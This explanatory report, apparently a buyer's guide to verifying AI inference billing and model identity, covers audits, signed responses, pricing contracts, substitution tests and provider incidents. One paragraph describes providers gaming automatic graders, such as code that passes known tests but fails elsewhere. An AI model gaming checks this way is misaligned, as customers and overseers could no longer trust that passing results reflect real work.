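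5. The auditor flags the answer if too many of the distances are large.

The main distance measure is total variation, the amount of probability that must move between tokens to make two distributions equal. If one version gives a token a probability of 90% and the other 80%, the distance is at least 0.1. With Llama-3-70B, the largest model tested, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps for an honest 16-bit server, 1.7% for an 8-bit version and 11% for the much smaller Llama-3-8B.

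An audit of one answer caught the 8-bit versions between 1.3% and 10.3% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. It caught smaller substitutes between 42% and 99% of the time. These rates are enough if the auditor repeats the audit often:

N = ln(η) / ln(1 − α·d)

If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing the cheating, the auditor needs about 3,000 audits when the chance of detecting one cheated answer is 1%, but only about 70 when it is 42%. The number of audits needed doesn't depend on how many requests the provider serves.

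Honest answers must almost never fail the audit, or 3,000 audits a day would soon lead to false accusations. None of the thousands of honest answers in the experiments failed. By fitting a curve to the rare large deviations, Guo and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1 in 100,000 honest answers would fail, or up to 6 in 100,000 with looser thresholds. They suggest tolerating three flagged answers a day. Even at the higher rate, an honest provider would exceed that limit on only about one day in 26,000. A provider that ran an 8-bit version on a tenth of its requests would exceed it on at least 30% of days, so its chance of staying within the limit every day for a month is at most about 2 in 100,000.

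Keeping the records reduced throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. The proofs took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference. For a provider that serves a billion requests a day, 3,000 proofs at 400 times the normal running time would add about 0.12% to total running time. For a host that serves 100,000 requests a day, the same proofs would take 12 times as long as all its other work. Small hosts would have to run far fewer audits, which would weaken the guarantees.

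Guo and colleagues present their method as independent of trusted hardware, but their prototype produces the proofs in an Intel enclave. The graphics chips don't need enclaves, so providers can keep using chips without them. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the Intel enclave, but they would require much more computation.

The method works with closed weights, and the proof covers the hidden tokens without revealing them. Guo and colleagues did not test it on inflated token counts, but they argue mathematically that adding false tokens amounts to running a different model, because the named model would not have taken the extra steps those tokens require. The argument is plausible, but the experiments used school mathematics and trivia questions, and a trial with padded reasoning would be more convincing. In the published algorithm, the server also chooses its own random seed, so it could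 generate several answers and keep the longest.

### Carrying the proof through a relay

A developer's proof is of little use if a relay can change the answer or the usage record before it reaches the customer. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signed field that existing APIs could add to their responses. The field contains hashes of the request and the complete response, and the signature ties the two together. The response includes the usage record, so a relay that changed the reported reasoning tokens from 8,000 to 10,000 would invalidate the developer's signature.

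Long answers usually arrive in small chunks. AEX hashes each one together with the result for the chunks before it:

chainᵢ = hash(chainᵢ₋₁, hash of chunk i)

The chain begins with the hash of the request. If a relay drops, reorders or edits a chunk, the final value no longer matches the signed one. If the connection breaks, the customer can tell an incomplete answer from a finished one.

Relays often have legitimate reasons to change a request, such as filling in default settings. Under AEX, a trusted relay signs a receipt that links the hash of the original request to the hash of the altered one, and it does the same when it changes an answer. Customers can choose which parts of the request must stay the same and which fields must remain absent.

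Some of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested reported thousands of unexplained input tokens. With AEX, a relay that added a long system prompt would have to declare the change. The receipt contains only hashes, so the customer would learn that the relay had altered the request but not what it had added.

AEX proves only that a particular company signed a particular response to a particular request, and the customer has to decide whose signatures to trust. It doesn't prove which weights ran, whether the developer added hidden instructions, or whether the count was true. TokenProv's signed receipts have the same limits, though they cover all the calls in an agent's task. Guan suggests combining AEX with an enclave, so that the enclave attests to the computation and the signature ties it to one request and its answer.

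So far Guan has tested AEX only on one computer, with a simulator in place of a language model. Checking a response took 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds. Wu and colleagues also mention AEGIS, which runs the relay's forwarding software inside an enclave. The customer's software checks the enclave before sending any readable text.

### What providers stand to lose

Confidentiality is the providers' strongest objection. For re-execution and activation records, the verifier needs the model's weights, and to check hidden reasoning it also needs the text that providers withhold to prevent copying. Attestation keeps both private but requires the inference program to be public, and that program may contain optimizations that a provider wants to keep from competitors. Sampled audits reveal the least, since the auditor sees only the distances.

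A 2.9% loss of throughput is small for a customer, but a provider with 10,000 chips would need about 300 more to serve the same traffic. Attestation also limits the provider's choice of chip suppliers. Guo and colleagues note that Google's and Amazon's own AI chips, among others, would need an expensive redesign to support it. Every software update also changes the attested hash, so the provider would have to publish each new version and customers would have to check it.

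These checks can also help honest providers find their own mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and prevented the model from choosing its most likely tokens. Some users received Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts. Replaying 10,000 tokens costs a few cents at typical prices, so a provider could run such a check continuously.

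None of these proofs can show that the reasoning was needed. Most can expose a secret instruction to think longer, because they cover the input as well as the model. But a developer could train a model to reason at unnecessary length, and its output would still pass verification.

| Proof | Were the billed tokens generated? | Did the named model generate them? | Were they needed? | Works with closed weights? | Whom or what the customer trusts |
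|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Yes, if the attested program counts them | Yes; for closed models, only that the weights stay the same | No | Yes | Hardware maker |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, but too slow for normal use | Yes, but too slow for normal use | No | Yes | Mathematics and the published commitment |
| Activation records | No | No, only that it processed them | No | Only if the verifier gets the weights | Verifier |
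| Re-execution with a shared seed | Yes, if the verifier sees the reasoning | Yes | No | Only if the verifier gets the weights | Verifier |
| Sampled audit | Probably, but untested | Yes, if cheating is frequent enough | No | Yes | Auditor and, in the prototype, Intel |
| AEX signature | No, only who signed the count | No, only who signed the answer | No | Yes | Signing companies |

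## Pricing rules and contract terms that reduce the need to check

Technical proof depends on the provider's cooperation and cannot show that the reasoning was needed. Customers can also try to change what they pay for, so that inventing tokens or substituting a model earns the provider less. Researchers have developed several such pricing rules, but most buyers will have to settle for ordinary contract terms.

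### Paying by the character

The simplest rule concerns visible text. A provider that charges by the token can report "Damascus" as four tokens instead of two and double the price of the word. Artola Velasco and colleagues looked for prices that would remove the reason to do this. They considered additive prices, where each token has a price and an answer costs the sum. An additive price never rewards a false split if, and only if, it has the form

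price of a text = Σ (number of times character σ occurs) · (price of σ)

The proof is short:

1. Suppose two ways of splitting the same text had different prices. Whenever the model generated the cheaper split, the provider could report the dearer one and earn more at no extra cost. All splits of a text must therefore cost the same.
2. The vocabulary contains every single character, so any text can be split into single characters.
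3. Because prices add up, that split costs the sum of its characters' prices. By the first step, every other split costs the same.

If the price of a text depends only on its characters, a provider cannot change it by reporting a different split into tokens. Prices may differ between characters, so a Chinese character could cost more than a Latin letter. If all characters cost the same, the rule must be a single price per character. Under a fixed price per token, the reported split can change the price if any token is longer than one character.

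To convert a per-token price to a per-character price, the provider multiplies it by the average number of tokens per character. At four characters per token, $20 per million tokens becomes $5 per million characters. "Damascus" then costs $0.00004, no matter how the provider splits it into tokens.

How much customers save when they pay by the character depends on how much the provider could overcharge undetected when billing by the token. Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated a provider that reported only ways of splitting the text into tokens that its model could plausibly have produced. With a small Llama model at a high temperature, the provider overcharged by up to 11.2% when the model could choose almost any token, and by 0.28% when the sampling rule was stricter. Pricing by the character also makes advertised prices easier to compare. Under per-token pricing, a host that charges $10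 per million tokens and reports twice as many tokens as it should earns as much per answer as an honest host charging $20, although its advertised price is half as high.

The provider's costs still depend on tokens, so its margin varies with the text. At the earlier example's cost of $5 per million tokens, the provider keeps 75% of its revenue on text with four characters per token, 50% with two, and nothing with one. Artola Velasco and colleagues set a price using answers to 600 prompts in several languages and tested it on 600 others. The average margin stayed about the same. For the small Llama model, 92% to 94% of answers remained profitable when the original margin was 20% to 60%.

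The answers that lost money were mostly in languages other than English. Russian and Chinese text takes more tokens per character, so providers earned less on it and customers paid less than before. Providers would also have a new reason to build tokenizers that fit more text into each token.

Pricing by the character doesn't help with hidden reasoning, because customers can't count characters they can't see. In the illustrative bill, the customer could check the $0.010 charge for the answer but not the $0.160 charge for reasoning. Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can still make its model wordier. An extra 400 characters would add $0.002 to the bill but only about $0.0005 to the provider's costs.

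A provider could charge only for visible characters and include the reasoning in that price, so it would earn nothing by inventing reasoning tokens. But to earn $0.170 on a 2,000-character answer, it would have to charge $85 per million characters, and adding 400 characters would earn it another $0.034. It would also save money on every reasoning token it skipped.

### Paying for results

Charging per character does not discourage model substitution, because the provider can charge the same price for text from a model that costs less to run. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) proposes paying for quality instead. The customer commits to a payment for each possible score. The provider then secretly chooses a model and answers, and an automatic evaluator scores the answer, for example by running code against tests. The customer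 uses past data on how often each model earns each score to find the lowest payments that make the strongest model the provider's most profitable choice.

Suppose a cheap model costs the provider 1 per task and passes 60% of the time, while a strong one costs 3 and passes 90% of the time. The customer pays t for a pass and nothing for a failure. The provider will use the strong model if

0.9t − 3 ≥ 0.6t − 1, or t ≥ 2/0.3 ≈ 6.67.

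The expected payment is 0.9 × 6.67 = 6, and the provider makes a profit of 3. The customer cannot negotiate this profit down, because the provider could earn the same 3 by using the cheap model and passing less often. A flat price of 6 would be worse for the customer, since the provider would use the cheap model and make a profit of 5.

The surplus can make the strong model too expensive to be worth buying. If a passed task is worth 10 to the customer, the contract for the strong model leaves the customer with 9 − 6 = 3. Paying a flat 1 for the cheap model leaves 6 − 1 = 5, so the customer should buy the cheap model. If the customer could see which model ran, the strong one would cost only 3 and leave 6. Attestation would therefore be worth up to 1 per task to this customer.

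The surplus arises because Saig and colleagues assume that payments can't be negative, a standard assumption in contract theory. If the provider agreed to pay a penalty of 3 for each failure, the customer could offer 3.67 for each pass. The expected payment would then equal each model's cost, 3 for the strong model and 1 for the cheap one. A slightly larger reward and penalty would make the strong model more profitable for the provider.

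### Why the contract works like a statistical test

A pass is evidence that the strong model ran. If the customer treats it as a test for the strong model, a false positive is a pass by the cheap model and a true positive is a pass by the strong one. Saig and colleagues prove that the lowest expected payment is

b / (1 − FP/TP)

where b is the difference in cost, and FP and TP are the probabilities of a false and a true positive. In the example, this is 2 / (1 − 0.6/0.9) = 6. If the provider has several cheaper models, FP is the rate for the one most likely to pass.

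The customer needs to know only an upper limit on b, not the provider's costs, but a loose limit is expensive. If the customer knows only that the difference is at most 3, the payment for a pass rises to 10 and the expected payment rises to 9.

Saig and colleagues calculated contracts for Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, all now old. They estimated each model's cost from its electricity use. Of the two sets of programming problems they used, the easier one required higher payments because the models' pass rates on it were closer together. Not knowing the exact costs raised the payments by about 15%.

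They also calculated contracts for conversations that another language model had scored from 1 to 10. The contract with the lowest expected payment paid $12.20 per million tokens for the highest-quality answers and nothing for the rest, which averaged $4.82 per million tokens. A contract designed to limit the largest payment averaged $5.48 and never paid more than $6.63. It paid nothing for the lowest scores, a base rate for most answers and a bonus for the best. A provider that dislikes risk would probably prefer the second contract, and its simple structure would be easier to write down.

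These were calculations from benchmark results, and no provider took part. Saig and colleagues acknowledge that real requests are much more varied than benchmark questions.

### When the score is noisy or can be gamed

An unreliable evaluator makes the contract more expensive. If the evaluator in the example gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, the strong model appears to pass 82% of the time and the cheap one 58%. The payment for a pass then has to rise to 8.33, which raises the expected payment to 6.83.

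Scoring tasks in batches reduces the influence of luck. Suppose the customer pays about 40.8 for a batch of ten tasks if at least nine pass, and nothing otherwise. With an accurate evaluator and independent tasks, the provider earns the payment 74% of the time if it uses the strong model and 5% if it uses the cheap one. The expected payment with the strong model is about 30, or 3 per task, which just covers that model's cost. A provider that used the cheap model for some or all of the batch would lose money on average. However, an honest provider earns nothing from 26% of its batches, so it would want a higher price or a large number of batches.

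Gaming is a more serious problem because it raises the cheap model's pass rate without improving its work. A provider might write code that passes the known tests but fails elsewhere, or imitate a style that an automatic grader scores highly. If this raised the cheap model's pass rate from 60% to 80%, the expected payment would have to triple to 18. At 90%, no payment for passing could make the strong model more profitable. Customers should keep the tests secret and change them regularly, as with identity tests.

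Careful scoring can also cost more than it saves. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* starting with a cheap check and paying for a better one only when the first result calls for it. They tested this on existing answers from three old OpenAI models. The cheap check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the expensive one was a human comparison with another model's answer. The best contract paid $0.03 for a long answer without further checks. It sent short answers to the human judge and paid $0.47 for those the judge preferred. This left the customer 14% better off than the best contract without a second stage. Length is easy to manipulate, so a real contract would need a cheap check that is harder to game.

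For programming tasks, the best time to run further tests depended on their cost. Cheap tests were best run on code that had passed all the initial ones, and more expensive tests on code that had failed them all. Very expensive tests were not worth running. Saig and colleagues also considered random inspections that can only reduce the payment, which suit software work because an inspection may reveal a security flaw.

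### When the provider also chooses how long to reason

A provider that is paid for results also has to decide how much reasoning to buy with its own money. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a provider that secretly chooses both the model and the number of tokens. The customer pays a share α of the value of the result. Accuracy after x tokens is

q(x) = M · (1 − e^(−k(x − b)))

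where M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, k is how quickly it gets there, and b is the number of tokens it uses before it can produce any correct answers. The provider's profit is α · q(x) − c · x, where c is its cost per token, and it does best with

x = b + ln(αMk/c) / k.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curve to six small open-weight models on two benchmarks, one for mathematics and one for general knowledge. On mathematics, the ceiling was 50% for Llama-3.2-1B and 82% for Llama-3.2-3B. They assumed that a token from the larger model cost four times as much. The table uses their fitted values to show what the provider would do at different shares. In the table, one point is the value of one percentage point of accuracy.

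| Share paid to the provider | Provider's best model | Tokens | Accuracy | Value left for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1B | about 510 | 43% | 37 points |
| 30% | 1B | about 660 | 47% | 33 points |
| 37% | 3B | about 590 | 71% | 45 points |
| 50% | 3B | about 660 | 74% | 37 points |
| 100% | 3B | about 800 | 78% | none |

In theory, the provider switches to the larger model at a share of about 37%, and the customer does best by paying just enough to cause the switch. When Sreenivas and Larson had a learning algorithm act as the provider, it switched at 41%. Across the pairs of models that had a switching threshold, the learned and predicted thresholds differed by up to about 16%. A customer who paid exactly the predicted 37% could therefore get the smaller model, so offering a little more is safer.

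Under this contract, the provider earns nothing by inventing tokens, because the customer does not pay for tokens, and it loses money on needless reasoning. It still has an incentive to stop reasoning too early. With a 50% share of the result's value, it generates about 660 tokens, compared with the 800 it would choose if it received the full value.

Some models are not worth their cost at any share. In one pairing, the provider always preferred the cheaper Llama model to a small DeepSeek reasoning model that used nearly 1,000 tokens before it could produce a correct answer. Sreenivas and Larson chose most of the other cost ratios to produce a switch, so the results don't show how common such switches would be. They also assume in their main theoretical model that checking the answer is free.

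### Letting providers bid on quality

An auction can also discourage needless reasoning. In *Test-Time Compute Games*, Artola Velasco and colleagues propose that a platform give providers sample questions and ask each for a quality level and a price. The provider that offers the most value after subtracting its price gets the work. It is paid the value of its own quality minus the net value the second-best bidder offered. Because this payment doesn't depend on the winner's own price, each provider does best by bidding its true cost and choosing the amount of reasoning that adds the most value.

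In the earlier example with two providers, the first provider can create $1.40 of value at a cost of $0.25 with little reasoning, a net value of $1.15. The second provider's best net value is $0.50, so the first provider wins, uses little reasoning and receives $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90. The total gain rises from $0.80 under the existing pricing to $1.15.

However, the customer gains only $0.50, less than the $0.55 under existing pricing, because the weak second bidder lets the winner keep most of the improvement. The auction ensures an efficient amount of reasoning but not a low price. Customers would also have to trust the platform to measure quality and run the auction honestly.

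### Terms a buyer can ask for

Saig, Garbuz and colleagues expect that a large organization could negotiate its own payment scheme. Most customers buy on standard terms, but they can use some of the same ideas when choosing a provider or negotiating a contract. The table compares possible terms with what providers documented or did as of late 2026.

| Term | What it limits | What the provider could still do | Current practice |
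|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on reasoning tokens | Largest charge per request | Inflate the count up to the cap | OpenAI lets customers cap reasoning and answer together |
| Fixed price per task | Inflated counts and needless reasoning | Use a cheaper model or stop early | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google list prices by the token |
| Notice of fallback | Undisclosed changes of model | Break the promise | According to Finout, Anthropic gives notice of safety fallbacks on Claude Fable 5 and charges the cheaper model's rate |
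| Notice of quantization | Undisclosed loss of precision | Break the promise | Some open-weight hosts label 8-bit versions |
| Fixed model version | Unannounced updates | Change the serving software | OpenAI says the model and price behind one of its aliases will change |
| Audit rights | False counts and hidden instructions | Falsify the logs | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not show customers the full reasoning |
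| Refunds and penalties | Profit from cheating | Cheat where detection is unlikely | Providers reimbursed about 80% of the fees disputed in Vaudit's review |

A cap on output tokens is the easiest term to get because some APIs already offer it as a setting. If a typical request uses 8,500 output tokens and the customer sets a limit of 10,000, the provider can add at most 1,500 false tokens, worth $0.03 at $20 per million. But a low cap will cut off some difficult requests, and OpenAI charges for the reasoning even if no answer appears. A customer could ask not to pay for such requests, though the provider would reasonably want a minimum cap in return.

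A cap also differs from an exact allocation. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (2026) models a service in which the customer can accept the provider's default amount of reasoning, choose another amount or leave. In the model, the provider always generates exactly the chosen number of tokens. A cap such as OpenAI's doesn't guarantee this, and even an exact number would be hard to verify if the reasoning stayed hidden.

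A fixed price per task gives the customer a predictable bill and makes the provider bear the cost of long reasoning. The provider will probably charge extra for that risk. It could still use a cheaper model, so the contract should make payment depend on passing an acceptance test. Both sides also need to agree on what counts as one task, or the provider could split a job into several billable pieces.

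Notice terms should cover everything that can change the output. For an open-weight model, this means the exact release, the precision of the weights and working memory, and any system prompt the host adds. For a closed model, the response should name the model that answered, and the bill should use that model's price. Such terms commit the provider to answering questions raised by an ambiguous test result, though they don't prove what it delivered.

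Customers should request a specific model version where one is available, and avoid aliases that can move to a newer model. Fixing the version makes monitoring more informative, because an ordinary update can no longer explain a sudden change in the results. It also helps to have a period when the old and new versions are both available, so that customers can run the same tests on each.

Audit rights matter most for hidden reasoning. The contract could require the provider to keep complete logs for a set period, such as 90 days, and let an independent auditor inspect requests that the customer selects afterwards. The auditor would sign a confidentiality agreement to partly address the provider's concern about copying. The logs should include the full input, because the token count alone would not reveal a secret instruction to think longer. Since the logs still come from the provider, the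 strongest version of this term would combine them with attestation or re-execution.

The refund should be larger than the overcharge, because detection is never certain. If better audit rights raised the chance of detection from 20% to 50%, the repayment needed to deter cheating would fall from five times the provider's gain to two times. A provider may therefore accept closer audits in exchange for smaller penalties. Customers of a small relay should also try to pay after the audit period, because they can't collect a penalty from a relay that has closed.

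## Interpreting an anomaly and disputing a charge

Refunds and penalties help only a customer who can show that something went wrong. The first sign is usually an anomaly, such as a failed identity test or a sudden rise in reasoning tokens. Cheating is one of several possible causes, and its probability depends partly on how common cheating is in general.

### What a positive test is worth

Suppose that 5% of endpoints secretly substitute another model, and that a test has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. Among 1,000 endpoints, the test would flag 40 of the 50 that substitute and about 48 of the 950 that don't. Only 40 of the 88 flagged endpoints, or 46%, would actually be substituting, so a customer who accused every flagged provider would be wrong more often than right.

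The same calculation is easier to repeat with odds:

odds after a positive test = odds before × (power ÷ false-alarm rate)

The odds of guilt start at 1 to 19, and each positive test multiplies them by 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16. One positive raises the odds to 16 to 19, the 46% above. A second independent positive raises them to 256 to 19, or 93%.

| Share of endpoints that substitute | Guilty after one positive test | Guilty after two independent positive tests |
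|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% |
| 5% | 46% | 93% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% |
| 46% | 93% | over 99% |

Nobody has measured the right starting figure for developers or established hosts. The last row may suit a popular shadow API, since Zhang and colleagues found mismatched fingerprints at 46% of the endpoints they audited. The first row's figure, or a lower one, probably suits a large developer with a reputation to protect.

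Before a customer accuses a provider, a lower false-alarm rate is worth some loss of power. If a stricter threshold cuts the power to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 1%, one positive test raises the probability of guilt from a starting rate of 5% to 76%, compared with 46% under the original test. If the original test flags an endpoint once and then passes it, the probability falls to 15%, so a customer who remembers only the failures will overestimate the case against the provider.

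### Why repeated tests are rarely independent

The 93% figure assumes that false alarms in the two tests are independent, but they often share a cause. For example, a relay may add the same harmless system prompt both times, or both tests may use the same outdated reference answers. Suppose that 2% of honest endpoints fail every time for such a reason and the remaining false alarms are random. The overall false-alarm rate is still 5%, but two positive tests now give a probability of only 62%.

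Faults on the provider's servers can also make test results depend on one another. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company's routing is "sticky", so once a request reached the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to reach it too. Ten tests in one conversation might therefore all reach the same faulty server, while another customer's tests find nothing wrong.

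The second test should therefore differ from the first as much as possible. The customer can run it on another day, with new prompts, new conversations, a newly collected reference and preferably another method. If a fingerprint of random choices and a rank-based test on ordinary prompts both fail, one quirk is less likely to explain both failures.

Even two independent failures show only that the service differs from the reference, not why. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show how much the causes can vary.

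### Anthropic's server faults in 2025

Anthropic serves Claude on several kinds of chip and through several cloud companies, and says it aims for the same quality on all of them. From August to early September 2025, it fell short of that because of three overlapping faults:

- On August 5, Anthropic's system began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change in load balancing on August 29 made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
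- On August 25, a faulty configuration on Google's TPU chips began giving high probabilities to unsuitable tokens, such as Thai or Chinese characters in English answers.
- A code change on the same day exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on two other models.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late that month. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic published its account on September 17, six weeks after the first fault began.

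About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A customer comparing Anthropic's own API with Google's could have found a real difference and easily mistaken it for partial substitution.

Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and attributes the drop in quality to the faults alone. This is the company's own account, but nothing in the public record shows that it lowered quality on purpose. The details also fit that account, since sending short requests to servers built for long ones is not an obvious way to save money.

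### Lower effort and lost reasoning in Claude Code

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026, it set the default reasoning effort to high. On March 4, it lowered the default to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says a message in the product explained the change. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. After complaints that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, Anthropic restored the higher setting on April 7.

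Anthropic introduced two other problems that spring. On March 26, it released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting earlier reasoning at every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also stopped the API from reading the conversation from its cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users used up their allowances faster than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

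The last change, on April 16, was an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm, but a broader evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20, published the full account on April 23, and reset all subscribers' usage limits.

Users had been reporting the decline since early March. By mid-April, Fortune (2026) had quoted the head of Claude Code on the lower default, which explained part of it. The day after the full account appeared, Fortune (2026) reported that some users still felt "gaslit" by the company's response, and several said they had canceled their subscriptions.

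Anthropic deliberately reduced the default effort and announced it. It also wrote the brevity instruction deliberately, but apparently expected no loss of quality. The deletion of reasoning was a bug. *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don't Control* (Panin, 2026) describes all three changes as intentional degradation, which Anthropic's account does not support. Panin, who runs a company that builds AI computing equipment, recommends that businesses run models on their own hardware.

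The named model answered, so none of this was model substitution. Anthropic says the API was unaffected. An identity test through the API would have passed while Claude Code was performing badly. A customer who ran the same task through the API at high effort could have traced the problem to the program and its settings.

### Hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and described it as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available. The system card, a long document about the model's safety, disclosed that Anthropic would deliberately limit the model's effectiveness on requests related to developing advanced language models, without telling users when it did so.

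According to the original text, quoted by Willison (2026), Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model". Many people nevertheless thought Anthropic would secretly switch to a cheaper model, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the program would default to a less capable one. Anthropic would instead alter the prompt, adjust the model's internal activations with steering vectors, or use a version with a small share of its parameters retrained. Using a retrained version would arguably still be substitution, because the customer would receive a different version of the model without notice. Altering the prompt would not be substitution, although the answers might be just as poor.

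Researchers learned about the policy from the system card, not from testing. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If the affected requests were spread randomly across traffic, a 250-request audit would have a 7% chance of including at least one. In practice they would come from the few customers who work on language models, so most audits would include none.

Anthropic reversed the policy a day after the release. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for refusing them. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". It explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses, and that hidden ones had let it release the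 model sooner. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records a revision on June 11.

Anthropic's own documents therefore establish that it intended to reduce quality without notice, but not that it intended to save money. The company's stated reasons were that its terms prohibit using Claude to build competing models and, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, that it did not want to help foreign adversaries.

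A visible fallback can also confuse a customer who looks for it in the wrong place. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event instead of the answer text, and people testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model did each task. On a later help page, Anthropic says users now see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Anthropic also says the safety checks cover files, search results and stored memory, so material the customer never typed can trigger a fallback.

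### OpenAI's metering error in November 2026

OpenAI's mistake with GPT-6.2 benefited customers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published on November 17, 2026, promised better results with fewer output tokens, so that subscribers could "get more done within your usage limits". For about a week, OpenAI also undercounted most subscribers' use of both models, which let them do even more than it had intended.

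TechRadar's *We’ve fixed this now, so the same work will use more* reports that OpenAI disclosed the error in a post on X. After the correction, users would reach their limits 40% faster with Astra and 25% faster with Sol, which means OpenAI had been counting only 71% of Astra usage (1 ÷ 1.4) and 80% of Sol usage. OpenAI did not charge for the difference and gave subscribers on four plans a one-time reset of their limits. The report does not say who discovered the error.

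A subscriber who began keeping records in the first week would have seen the same work suddenly consume 40% more of the allowance. Those accurate records would not have shown that OpenAI was inflating usage, because the first week's baseline was mistakenly low. Some Reddit users suspected that OpenAI was short of computing capacity and wanted to cut what subscribers received. The jump makes that suspicion understandable, but nobody has produced evidence for it, and a deliberate discount followed by a public correction would have been an odd way to reduce the allowance.

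### What to do after a positive test

The customer should work through the cheap explanations before approaching the provider, and should save the evidence throughout.

1. Check the settings, versions and prices. The customer should compare the model name, effort, system prompt and client software with those in use before the anomaly, and look for notices of fallback. Panin cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10% between two versions in 2023. The newer version had added formatting around the code. On OpenAI's forum, a user called kevin, in *Anyone getting underbilled for 3.6 terra?*, expected a charge of $13 to $14 and found one of $0.09. Another user suggested free daily tokens, a recent 20% price cut and a filter that might have hidden other projects' usage.

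2. Repeat the test on fresh prompts. The customer should again fix the number of requests and the threshold in advance, and start a new conversation for each request unless the complaint concerns long conversations. It helps to change one thing at a time. If the anomaly appears in an app but not in the API, the app's settings are the likely cause. If it appears through a relay but not through the developer, the customer should ask the relay first.

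3. Preserve the raw evidence. The customer should add the complete request and response and the software version to the usual log. Small fields can matter. In *Complimentary Tokens Being Charged (Again)* (2026), a customer who complained of being charged for free tokens had kept a field in the API's response that named OpenAI as the payer. The charge remains an unconfirmed report, but OpenAI can check that field against its own records. Customers should also save the sales page, the price list and the terms as they stood on the day of purchase.

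4. Ask the provider specific questions. "Is this really Opus?" invites a general reassurance. It is better to send 20 request identifiers and ask which model version answered each one, at what effort, with what added instructions, and whether any fault affected those servers. The customer should offer to share the conversations themselves. Anthropic says its privacy controls prevented engineers from examining problematic conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which slowed its 2025 investigation.

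5. Dispute a stated amount. The complaint should describe what the customer measured, such as "these answers differ from the developer's API at a false-alarm rate of 1%", and leave out the word fraud. It should include the calculation, cite the contract term, and meet any deadline for billing disputes.

The amount to dispute is simple to calculate for a duplicate charge, but for substitution it depends on an estimate of how many requests went to the cheaper model. Suppose a customer sent a relay 100,000 requests at the earlier price of $0.174 each, and a test suggests that 30% went to Claude Haiku 5.5 instead of Claude Opus 5.5. Haiku would have cost one fortieth as much, or about $0.004 per request, so the overcharge is about $5,090. If the test's lower bound is 18%, the customer can be more confident of an overcharge of about $3,050. Claiming this lower figure while asking for the relay's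 logs is easier to defend than claiming the full $17,400.

The refunds in Vaudit's review show that a complaint can succeed without establishing the cause, so a customer who mainly wants the money back may not need to prove intent.

### The lawsuit over Claude Max usage

The court case that has advanced furthest concerns how much usage a subscription includes, not hidden tokens or model identity. Karl Kahn, a subscriber, filed *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), a proposed class action, in federal court in San Francisco in June 2026. A consolidated complaint later added Solomon Smith, a computer-science student.

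Anthropic's website offered "5x more usage than Pro" for $100 a month and "20x more usage than Pro" for $200. The Pro plan costs $17 to $20. The multiples apply to each five-hour session, but subscribers also face weekly limits, which do not rise proportionally. The plaintiffs calculate that for Claude Sonnet 4, the two Max plans provide 3.5 and 6 times as much weekly usage as Pro. If they are right, a subscriber on the $200 plan pays ten times as much as a $20 Pro subscriber for six times the weekly usage. Kahn alleges that one full session could use 15% of his weekly allowance, so seven full sessions would exceed it.

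On September 22, Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the subscribers were ignoring what its promises actually stated (Berg, 2026, *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*). It also said reasonable consumers would understand the multiples to apply per session, and pointed to disclosures on its website (NDTV, *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*). When Kahn first sued, The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max* noted that the weekly limits were not secret.

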